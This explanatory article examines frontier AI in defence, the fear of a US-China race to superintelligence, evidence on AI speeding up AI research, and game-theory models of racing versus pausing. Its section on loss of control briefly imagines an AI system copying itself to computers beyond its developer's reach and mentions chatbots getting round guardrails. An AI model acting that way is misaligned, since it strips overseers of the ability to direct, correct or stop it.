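# Frontier AI in national security and the fear of a race toward superintelligence

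## What a race toward superintelligence means

A race toward superintelligence is a competition in which each side hurries to build AI far more capable than people because it fears the other will do so first. In most accounts, the two sides are the United States and China. Fear of such a race has grown over the same period that governments have begun to use the most capable AI models in defence and intelligence work, a more ordinary development. Policy papers and news reports often treat the race and this government use as one subject, which is easy to do because several of the main terms have no settled meaning.

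### The terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI's o3 was a frontier model in the first half of 2025 but is not one now. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) records that it matched the 175th-best of 150,000 contestants in competitive programming. Because the frontier moves, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets no threshold of size or computing power, and it treats the boundary as also depending on a model's tools, permissions and surroundings. This matters for defence because a model with access to a live military network is, in practice, rather different from the same model when it can only answer questions.

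*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people. For example, a single AGI system could do the desk work of an accountant, a translator and a supply officer without being rebuilt for each job. Definitions differ in how much ability they require. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, requires only the ability of the median person. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires that of the most competent humans. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists further definitions, some based on economic effects. People disagree about when AGI will arrive, or whether it already has, partly because they define it differently.

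*Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. *AI as IA* (2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's description of an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually every domain. Genewein and colleagues describe a system that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and would do so in a tenth of the time or less. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, do not qualify because each is superhuman in only one domain. For the same reason, an autonomous fighter jet that outflies every human pilot would not be a superintelligence or a sign that one is near.

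An *intelligence explosion* is rapid progress that feeds on itself because AI does the research that improves AI. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a loop in which more capable models supply more research labour, which adds to total research effort and so yields more capable models. Whether this loop leads to an explosion depends on whether research speed rises faster than the difficulty of further progress. Suppose one step in capability takes twelve months and every step doubles the speed of research. If all steps are equally hard, the next ones take six months, then three, then one and a half, and the total time for all steps, however many there are, never exceeds twenty-four months. If each step instead needs twice as much research as the one before, every step takes twelve months and progress does not speed up.

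Genewein and colleagues call the runaway case hyperbolic growth. If capability C grows at a rate of kC^p, where k is a positive constant, then p = 1 gives ordinary exponential growth, while any p above 1 makes C reach infinity at a finite date. Physical quantities don't become infinite, and friction of some kind normally slows such growth into an S-curve. Nobody knows when that would happen for AI research, because its automation has only just begun.

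*Security dilemma* is an older term from international relations for a situation in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe. Imagine that Washington pays for a huge data centre to protect its lead. Beijing cannot tell from satellite photographs whether the computers inside will serve hospitals, support hacking or train a superintelligence, so it builds one too. Washington then takes Beijing's data centre as proof that it needed its own. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that measurements of what a system can do are imprecise. Two governments could therefore study the same systems and disagree about who is ahead. The pressure to race is greatest if leaders believe that the winner would gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.

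*Loss of control* means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. For example, a system might copy itself to computers beyond its developer's reach and carry on working there. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes a passive form, in which people rely on AI so heavily for important decisions that they gradually lose control. A military staff that had forgotten how to plan without its models would be an example. The term is used loosely, and *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out that a chatbot that gets round one of its guardrails technically counts. Apollo Research, a research organisation, has proposed three bands: "deviation" for harm below the level of national consequences, "bounded" loss of control for severe damage that is hard but not impossible to contain, and "strict" loss of control for maximal and permanent damage. People who fear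 a race to superintelligence mostly mean the strict kind.

Racing is usually linked to loss of control through what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a race to the bottom, in which competitors cut safety precautions step by step to gain an edge. Official bodies differ over how much attention loss of control deserves. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), South Korea's AI Safety Institute includes it in its mandate, while the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation concentrates on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

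### Three claims that people run together

"The AI race" can refer to any of three claims: that governments are adopting frontier models, that the United States and China compete in AI, and that the two countries are racing to build superintelligence. Each claim needs different evidence, and any one could be true while the other two are false.

An intelligence agency can justify buying a model to translate foreign documents without pointing to a rival or holding any opinion about superintelligence. Amadori and colleagues sort expert views into three "doctrines". Under one of them, the "replacement doctrine", AI takes over much of the work that people now do, but it doesn't give any state a weapon that defeats all others or end civilisation. A defence ministry that believed this could still use frontier models throughout its offices.

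Countries can also compete intensely over AI without racing to build superintelligence. They compete over chips, engineers, customers and technical standards, as they have over telephone networks and electric cars, and companies can carry on most of this competition whether or not their governments use the products. Rendall and colleagues see China in roughly this way, because it does not, at least in public, talk or behave as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They doubt that Washington has consistently acted that way either, given that it has repeatedly loosened export controls on advanced chips.

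The racing claim is the most demanding of the three, and it too can be true without the others. A race is a kind of contest, but it does not require the commercial and military competition that people usually mean by "competing in AI". Two secret state laboratories could be racing even if they sold nothing and supplied nothing to their own armed forces. The early nuclear arms race came close to this, since the two sides had no customers to compete for and the laboratories worked for years before any air force had a bomb to carry.

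A government can also race against a rival that isn't racing. Fear of a German atomic bomb was a main reason for the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first nuclear weapons, yet Allied investigators found in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near having one. Rendall and colleagues worry about a variant of this mistake, in which China is not racing now but may feel compelled to start once the United States acts on the belief that it is. The claim that there is a race could then become true because enough people acted on it.

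### From Bostrom's book to late 2026

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the main ideas together for a wide readership, including the idea that an intelligence explosion might give one project a decisive strategic advantage. The best-known government documents of the following years dealt with AI adoption and competition, and paid little attention to superintelligence. In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan, primarily an industrial strategy, to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned in its final report of March 2021 that the United States was unprepared to defend itself or compete in the age of AI, and urged the armed forces and intelligence agencies to be ready for AI by 2025. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department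 restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, citing military uses and human rights abuses.

In June 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays arguing that whoever controlled superintelligence could probably overpower everyone else. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to compete fiercely for a lead, part of which it could later give up to make the technology safe. In October Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that democracies might turn superiority in AI into a "durable advantage". The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, then recommended racing to acquire AGI through a "Manhattan Project-like program".

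In 2025, the Trump administration titled its AI action plan *Winning the Race*. But that same year, Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang warned in *Superintelligence Strategy* that officials in a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind.

By late 2026 the argument had become less hypothetical. In early November METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on unusually deep access to the company. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that a basic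 measure of prediction error in OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now all expect "superhuman AI researchers" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows down. The term roughly means that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. The most bullish of them had previously given even odds of reaching that point before 2029. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that superintelligence would follow within a year if the acceleration compounds, but called that extrapolation naive. Davidson considers the METR findings strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow. Within two weeks, Croxton (2026) had brought the forecasts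 to military readers in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, an article in the trade publication *Defense One*.

### What the models can do and who owns them

Current models are already well ahead of human experts at some kinds of work. The frontier model results listed by Genewein and colleagues include a proof of finite-time blowup for the forced Navier–Stokes equations (a famous problem about the motion of fluids), the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, with draft repairs. Finding security flaws has obvious military relevance. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are rising fast in publicly available models and becoming harder to measure.

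The inputs to AI development are growing too, whether or not there is an intelligence explosion. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware provides about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms make each unit of computing go about three times as far. Together, these increase effective computing power roughly tenfold a year.

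The main difference from the nuclear case is that private companies build the strongest AI models. The US Army directed the Manhattan Project, and the government owned the plants and the bombs. No state owns the leading AI systems like this. Governments negotiate to buy access from firms that also sell to other customers. Several of these firms have their own reasons to hurry. According to Amadori and colleagues, OpenAI, Meta, the start-up Safe Superintelligence and China's Alibaba are among the companies that openly aim at superintelligence, so a race could run between firms in one city as easily as between two countries. Rendall and colleagues also see nothing in AI yet like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

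Much of the secrecy around frontier AI is commercial. Anthropic removed from METR's public report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". But Anthropic has also publicly disclosed the kind of milestone that the Manhattan Project would probably have kept secret. As Cotra notes, it stated in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress.

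### Why the evidence can disagree

The question of a race has several parts, and no single method covers them all. Strategic arguments and mathematical models predict what governments would do if certain assumptions held. A simulated crisis records what particular officials, or particular language models, did in an invented scenario. Contracts, court filings and accounts of operations provide evidence of present use, but only of the part that somebody made public. Plans, budgets and chip counts are better guides to what a country can do than to what its leaders want. Surveys and studies of language measure what people fear and how they talk, which may differ greatly from both. Racing can therefore be rational for both sides in a model while documents suggest that one side is not racing, and both findings can be right. People can also disagree about the same evidence. METR reported that much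 of what Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure of them. Details also change as reports are repeated. Lifland and colleagues describe METR's comparison as one with Anthropic's historical rate of progress, while Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes it as one with the year before.

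## The argument that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate

Most people who want the United States to race argue that the first country to build superintelligence could dominate all the others. If so, coming second would be a disaster, and almost any sacrifice to come first would seem justified. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* called this kind of lead a decisive strategic advantage. The book defined it as advantages "sufficient to enable [one] to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against racing to AGI*, 2025). This bar is so high that the United States, with the world's most powerful armed forces, does not come close to meeting it, since it cannot dictate terms to China or even to North Korea.

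The argument that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate has four premises: AI starts to do AI research; this makes a small lead grow into a large one; the leader turns that lead into military or economic power; and its rivals can neither catch up nor deter it. The conclusion needs all four. Someone who gives each premise a 70% chance, assuming that the ones before it hold, should put the conclusion at about 24%. A defence ministry could reasonably plan for an outcome with a 24% chance, but calling it inevitable would be a mistake.

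Bostrom's version of the argument depends on how long the leading project takes to get from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and on how far behind the next project is. If the transition takes days and the runner-up is months behind, the leader finishes before anyone else has begun. If it takes decades, several projects will go through it together, and none is likely to get far enough ahead to dominate. Bostrom thought a transition of months or a few years could lead to either outcome. Ten years later, in *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted a fast transition. He imagined something like a hundred million automated researchers fitting a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less.

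### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

In 2024 this was only a forecast. By November 2026 there were measurements to set against it, of which the most direct is METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Cotra argues that a doubling is more impressive than it sounds. A model's capability depends on the computing power that goes into its training, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for capabilities as a whole to grow twice as fast. (With the growth rates that Genewein and colleagues estimate, the figure comes out slightly higher, at 3.2.)

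Better algorithms require both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, research output is proportional to √(L × K), where L is labour and K is computing power. When K grows no faster than before, speeding up research s times takes s² times the labour. Cotra allows for a speed-up of two to three times, which takes four to nine times the labour. She settles on about ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put their own figure at about twelve. Such self-reports may be unreliable, since experienced programmers in a 2025 METR trial believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

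*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which OpenAI published on 22 November, gives the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns to predict text, before its developer trains it to follow instructions or reason at length. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the piece of text that came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. 虎嗅网's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026), a Chinese article about the post, gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as most researchers do, the typical probability assigned to the correct next piece of text rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4.

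Cotra and Denain, together with Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models tested on the same held-back sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The faster pace matters because some abilities seem to appear at particular levels of loss. According to 虎嗅网, models became transformative in mathematics and cybersecurity once loss fell below 0.8, began to produce a steady stream of new results on open mathematical problems at about 0.76, and might change abruptly again somewhere between 0.68 and 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.69 would take a little over five months at the new rate and more than three years at the old one.

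The record is much weaker evidence about what caused the bend. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the discussion site LessWrong, points out that the bend coincides with a model that Greg Brockman of OpenAI described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI had also failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years before that. If the company then fixed the problem and applied a backlog of human ideas, the line would bend just as sharply without any help from AI, and the spurt would end when the backlog ran out.

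Loss also leaves out a large part of what makes current models capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn by trial and reward to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although almost three years of obvious progress separate them. AI therefore advanced even while the line was flat up to 2025, and the steep line in 2026 need not mean that it is advancing seven times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet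 och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broader indices of capability did not break from their trends when loss did. The measurement itself may also be unreliable, because the held-back sample was small and OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into pieces. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact.

METR's finding about Anthropic also has a rival explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread still running in late 2026, nostalgebraist (2024) observes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Neither company has doubled its pace twice, so Anthropic may simply have benefited from reasoning training later. Epoch AI, a research group, likewise found that three of the four measures it examined sped up at around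 the time reasoning models arrived. METR had far better access than its critics and still attributes most of the current speed-up to AI, but it relied heavily on evidence that the public cannot see. AI clearly does a good deal of AI research already and will probably do most of it soon, but it is harder to say how much of the acceleration it has caused so far.

### Whether a small lead would grow

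Suppose AI does take over AI research, and each step in capability then takes half as long as the one before: twelve months, six, three and so on. Two countries follow this path, one of them three months ahead. After a year, the leader has finished its first step and the follower is three-quarters of the way through it. When the leader finishes its tenth step, just before the end of the second year, the follower is about to finish its third.

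Even so, the follower will finish its own tenth step three months after the leader did. Compounding increases the leader's advantage during those three months, but the lead will not last longer unless the leader uses the time to hold the follower back. Whether the leader dominates depends on what it can do in that time.

Real research may not compound like this. Davidson breaks the loop into stages and finds the most room for doubt where extra labour has to become extra research, because experiments need computing power as well as researchers. The doubling at Anthropic is evidence against economists who expected a shortage of computing power to cancel out most of the extra labour, but the shortage could still slow research later. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) examines the further worry that some inventions are useful only in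 very large training runs. In a made-up example, one invention improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and by a factor of four in a run with a hundred thousand times as much computing power. If most progress were like that, a country could not race ahead on software alone. Davidson thinks the effect is real but probably small, and expects full automation to make progress two or three times faster even if no explosion follows.

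So far, leads between companies have become shorter. Epoch AI calculates that GPT-4 stayed at the top of its capabilities index for roughly a year after March 2023, and that the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. This gives little support to the idea that being ahead makes it easier to stay ahead, but it doesn't refute it, because the feedback loop had barely started in those years and companies keep some of their strongest models to themselves. The size of the American lead over China is a separate question.

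### What a leader could do with its lead

Aschenbrenner's main analogy for how technology becomes power is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with technology a few decades ahead of Iraq's routed a large Iraqi army in about a hundred hours of ground fighting. Aschenbrenner reasons that if superintelligence can fit decades of military research into a year or so, a lead of a year or two in building it could be just as decisive. The essays describe sensors good enough to find the quietest submarines and swarms of tiny drones.

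Somebody would still have to build all this. The American F-35 fighter took nearly fourteen years to get from the main development contract to its first combat-ready squadron, and faster thinking would have shortened only part of that. Rendall and colleagues report the sceptics' point that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before anyone can use them. Believers in rapid change have two good answers. First, some weapons need no factory. A superintelligence that was good at hacking could attack a rival's power grid with the computers it already had. Second, factories can move much faster than in peacetime, as they did in the Second World War, especially if AI designs the machines and runs the production lines. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half of the experts gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten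 times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. But five years is far longer than a three-month lead, so the procurement objection remains strong against short leads, though it is much weaker against long ones.

*Superpowers and AGI*, a 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security, offers a framework for how the United States or China might gain or lose power and influence as AGI arrives. Tracking these gains and losses is more useful than Bostrom's all-or-nothing test if AGI spreads over many years and nobody ever dominates.

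A state might gain power by putting AGI to work in its ministries and factories sooner than its rival, even if the rival had invented it. Britain sent the first tanks into battle in 1916, but Germany made better use of them in 1940. A state might also gain power by selling access to AGI on terms that leave its customers dependent. It could lose power if AGI put so many people out of work that they turned against the state, if frightened allies drew closer to its rival, or if it lost control of its own AI systems.

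### Whether rivals could still deter the leader or catch up

China keeps nuclear weapons on submarines and mobile launchers. To disarm it, an attacker would have to find and destroy almost all of them at once, or build a nearly perfect missile defence. In an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection commissioned by the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House and the RAND Corporation, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that either would work. According to Rendall and colleagues' summary of the essay, he thinks even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome some countermeasures.

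Simple arithmetic supports Fearon's argument. If an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of a country's 200 hidden launchers, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99^200, or about 13%, and on average two survive. This calculation treats each attempt as independent, but in practice failures would probably cluster, because a sensor that one kind of decoy can fool will miss every launcher that uses the decoy. The attacker could not rehearse the strike and would lose at least one city if it went wrong.

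Rendall and colleagues reply that states might fear for their deterrents even without good reason, and might then be quick to fire in a crisis. They are probably right, but this shows only that a race would be dangerous, not that its winner would dominate. They also liken people who speculate about what a superintelligence could do to a nuclear deterrent to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a good reason not to feel safe, but it is an equally good reason to question Aschenbrenner's argument, which requires us to be sure that the leader would succeed.

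A more promising reply is that the leading country could get much of what it wanted without disarming anyone. Nuclear weapons deter invasion, but it is hard to imagine China threatening nuclear war because the American economy had grown tenfold or Chinese exporters had lost their customers. The leader could outproduce its rivals, pay their allies to switch sides and persuade their voters. This enormous advantage would still fall short of Bostrom's definition, since a rival with nuclear weapons could refuse the most extreme demands. Such a rival could also threaten the leader's data centres before the lead became decisive.

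Rivals may not need to stop the leader if they can steal from it. A frontier model's weights, the numbers that training produces, fit on hardware one person can carry, and a thief who copies them gets the result of a very expensive training run. Rendall and colleagues mention the view that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. Aschenbrenner agreed with much of this, complained that American laboratories were practically giving their secrets to China, and wanted the government to tighten their security.

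Stealing a model would help a country only to a limited extent, even if the leader's security were poor. A country with a tenth of the leader's chips could run only about a tenth as many copies of the model. A stolen model would also go out of date quickly during an intelligence explosion. By the end of the two-year example, a three-month-old copy would be seven steps behind. A spy who stayed in place and sent a new copy every week would be much more useful to the thief.

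### The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949

The closest thing to a historical test is the period when only the United States had nuclear weapons, between its first nuclear test in July 1945 and the Soviet Union's in August 1949. The monopoly helped end the war with Japan. It also let the United States send most of its soldiers home and still promise to defend Western Europe against a much larger Soviet army. During the Berlin blockade of 1948, President Truman sent B-29s, the type of bomber that had attacked Hiroshima, to Britain as a warning to Moscow.

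Yet the monopoly had not prevented the Soviet Union from imposing the blockade, four months after Communists seized power in Czechoslovakia with Soviet support. It did not prevent a Communist victory in China either. In 1946 Washington proposed to put atomic energy under international control, on terms that would have let it keep its bombs until the system was working, and Moscow refused. The monopoly gave the United States little leverage partly because it had very few bombs, about nine in 1946 and some fifty in 1948, and partly because it did not want to start another world war against a recent ally. The monopoly then ended years earlier than most American intelligence analysts had expected, partly because Klaus Fuchs and other spies had given the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, which the first Soviet bomb closely copied.

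All this counts against the assumption that a country with a unique weapon gets its way. But superintelligence would differ from the bomb in ways that could make it more useful to its owner. It could design a better version of itself, which a bomb cannot do. The United States also needed years to make its first few dozen bombs, whereas a company can copy a model as fast as it can find chips to run it on. Other differences favour the rivals. China now has a nuclear deterrent, which Stalin lacked in 1948. American aircraft detected the Soviet nuclear test from the traces it left in the atmosphere, but nothing so unmistakable would mark the day a model became superintelligent. A government could therefore have a decisive advantage without being sure of it, or demand surrender from a rival that did not believe the advantage existed.

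### From the argument to a Manhattan Project

People who believe that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage see a race that can be won. By contrast, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that there is no "GDP race", because no level of GDP would let a country say that it had won. For racing to make sense, it must also be possible to build AGI soon, it must matter greatly who controls it, and some rival must be racing already or be likely to start. People who accept all of this tend to oppose anything that slows their own side and to favour anything that slows the other. OpenAI, for example, has argued that rules on the use of copyrighted material would hurt American chances against China. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how a general concern about misuse of AI turned, in about 2021 and 2022, into a concern that China might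 reach AGI first and gain "unspecified advantages". Advocates of racing have indeed often left those advantages vague.

The boldest proposal is still the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 recommendation to Congress for a "Manhattan Project-like program". It would have given the executive branch money and multi-year contracting authority to pay AI, cloud and data-centre companies to pursue AGI. The defence secretary would have given their supplies the government's top priority rating, which obliges manufacturers to fill those orders before others. Despite its name, the proposal resembles a very large procurement programme more than Los Alamos, the secret laboratory that developed the first atomic bombs.

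Aschenbrenner's design is closer to the original. In his plan, the leading laboratories join a national effort, more or less voluntarily, by 2027 or 2028. Their researchers move to a secure site, Congress spends trillions of dollars on chips and power stations, and close allies take part. The companies survive as something like defence contractors. Any such project would need rules for who may order a training run and who may stop one. It would also need a source of income, because companies now pay for their data centres partly by selling their models, and a project that kept its best models secret would give up those sales.

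Supporters have a reasonable case for centralising. Governments are better than start-ups at protecting secrets from foreign spies. If three companies each have a third of the best chips, one project that pooled them could train a model three times as large as any of the companies could alone. American companies would also no longer need to cut corners for fear of falling behind one another, so a project with a six-month lead could spend four of those months checking that its systems were safe. Aschenbrenner particularly emphasised this last benefit.

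The objections are at least as serious. If the project provoked China into racing, as Rendall and colleagues fear, its leaders would be unwilling to give up any of their lead to work on safety. Secrecy would keep out many of the outside researchers who might find faults. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if AGI does bring a decisive advantage, whoever controls it could use it for malevolent ends. A president with sole control of a superintelligence might not need the consent of Congress or anyone else. A government project might also fail to keep its secrets, as happened at Los Alamos, where Klaus Fuchs spied for the Soviet Union. Such projects are also hard to stop. When it became clear in late 1944 that there would be no German bomb, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, but almost everyone else kept working.

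## What game theory says about racing and pausing

Whether a country should race depends partly on what it expects its rival to do. Game theory is the mathematics of choices like this, and researchers have applied it to AI races since at least 2013. Their models show which beliefs would make racing or pausing the sensible choice, but they can't predict what Washington or Beijing will do.

A player's *best response* is the choice that serves it best given what the other player does. An outcome is *stable*, or a Nash equilibrium, if each player's choice is a best response to the other's, so that neither can gain by changing course alone. Everyone driving on the right is stable because nobody wants to be the only person driving on the left, but everyone driving on the left is stable too. A stable outcome can also be terrible for every player.

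### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

Suppose two countries, A and B, must each decide whether to race or pause without knowing the other's choice. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each would most like to race while the other pauses. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **A races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

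If B pauses, A gets 12 by racing and only 10 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. A should therefore race whatever B does, and so should B. They end up with 1 each, when they could have had 10 each by pausing. Promises to pause don't help, because each country would want to break its promise even if it were sure that the other would keep its own.

A *trust game* can differ from this only in the payoff for racing alone, which is 2 instead of 12 in the next table. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses these payoffs to describe a race to superintelligence.

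| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now each country's best response is to do whatever the other does. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, and a country would race only because it feared that the other would. (In Katzke and Futerman's table the 2 and the 0 are swapped, but that order does not fit their description of the game.) Which of the two readings applies depends on whether a country would rather win alone than have nobody race.

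### Why knowing more about a rival can be dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the first well-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build a transformative AI. Each has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 for its own success, 0 for a disaster and 1 − e for a rival's success, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

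According to Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, two teams with maximum enmity and μ = 2 face no risk of disaster if neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if each also knows the other's.

A team that knows nothing has to choose one level of safety for close contests and easy wins alike. With these numbers, the speed it would gain by cutting corners never outweighs the added risk. When everyone knows everything, the team in second place can work out how much safety it would have to give up to overtake. At maximum enmity it will give up that much as long as it keeps any chance of success, so the leader has to reduce its own safety to match the size of its lead. The leader can take every precaution if it is ahead by 1 or more, but runs a 90% risk of disaster if it is ahead by 0.1.

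Adding teams usually raises the risk. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, going from two teams to five raises the risk from zero to 60%. Reducing enmity lowers the risk. For two teams with the same lack of information, and with the importance of skill (μ) set to 1, halving enmity cuts the risk from 50% to zero. More information is not always harmful, since knowing every team's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own when enmity and the importance of skill are both low.

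If the result applies to real laboratories, public measurements showing that two of them are nearly equal in capability could make both less careful. But the teams in the model choose only once and can't react to each other. They also learn how capable the other teams are, but not whether any of them has stopped.

### A model in which pausing can pay

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also assumes that safety slows development, but it allows a catastrophe to be far worse than losing. Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose to race or pause. The *capability gap*, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead in areas such as computing power and research. *Technological uncertainty*, σ, determines how reliably a lead turns into victory. If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where e is now the mathematical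 constant, about 2.718. This probability is 50% with no gap and 88% with a gap of 0.2 and σ = 0.1.

The *winner's advantage*, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, so the loser gets nothing if W is 1. If either state builds a system that nobody can control, both get −C, where C is the *cost of uncontrolled superintelligence*. When W and C are both 1, the drop from losing to catastrophe is as large as the drop from winning to losing.

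A state that races and wins runs a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers, while one that pauses and still wins runs no risk. But racing against a pausing rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ), or about 4.5 when σ is 0.1.

Suppose the two states are equal, W is 1 and σ is 0.1. If the rival pauses, pausing gives an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. Racing raises the chance of winning to 82%, but 15% of those wins end in catastrophe, so racing is worth 0.6949 − 0.1226C. The state should therefore race if C is below 1.59 and pause if it is higher.

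If the rival races, pausing is worth 0.1824 − 0.1226C and racing is worth 0.425 − 0.15C. Racing is then the better choice until C reaches 8.86. This threshold is so much higher because pausing alone reduces the risk of catastrophe only from 15% to about 12%.

| One state's payoff | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| It races, rival pauses | 0.572 | 0.327 | −0.531 |
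| It pauses, rival races | 0.060 | −0.185 | −1.044 |
| Both race | 0.275 | −0.025 | −1.075 |

When C is 1, this is a prisoner's dilemma, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption, their name for any case in which a race is the only stable outcome. When C is 3, it is a trust game, which they call Trust. When C is 10, each state should pause even if the other races, and they call this Safe Harmony.

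The fourth situation, Subversion, arises only when one state is well ahead. If C stays at 3 but the frontrunner has a lead of 0.2, the frontrunner is so likely to win that it should pause even if the laggard races. The laggard has a 12% chance of winning if both pause and a 38% chance if it races alone, which is enough to make racing worthwhile. The frontrunner therefore pauses and the laggard races, much as American opponents of a one-sided moratorium fear.

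The thresholds change a lot with the assumptions. Reducing W from 1 to 0.7 lowers them to about 0.8 and 5.9, because losing is less bad. Doubling σ lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because extra speed is less likely to decide the race. If racing carries a 5% risk instead of 15%, the first threshold rises to 2.9, but the second falls to 5.2, because a state that takes fewer safety shortcuts also gains less speed.

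In the model, one state gets superintelligence even when both pause, so the 0.5 in the top row of the table is an even chance of owning a safe one. A moratorium under which nobody built superintelligence might be worth more or less than 0.5. Roussel and colleagues also describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations one of the two states always gets it.

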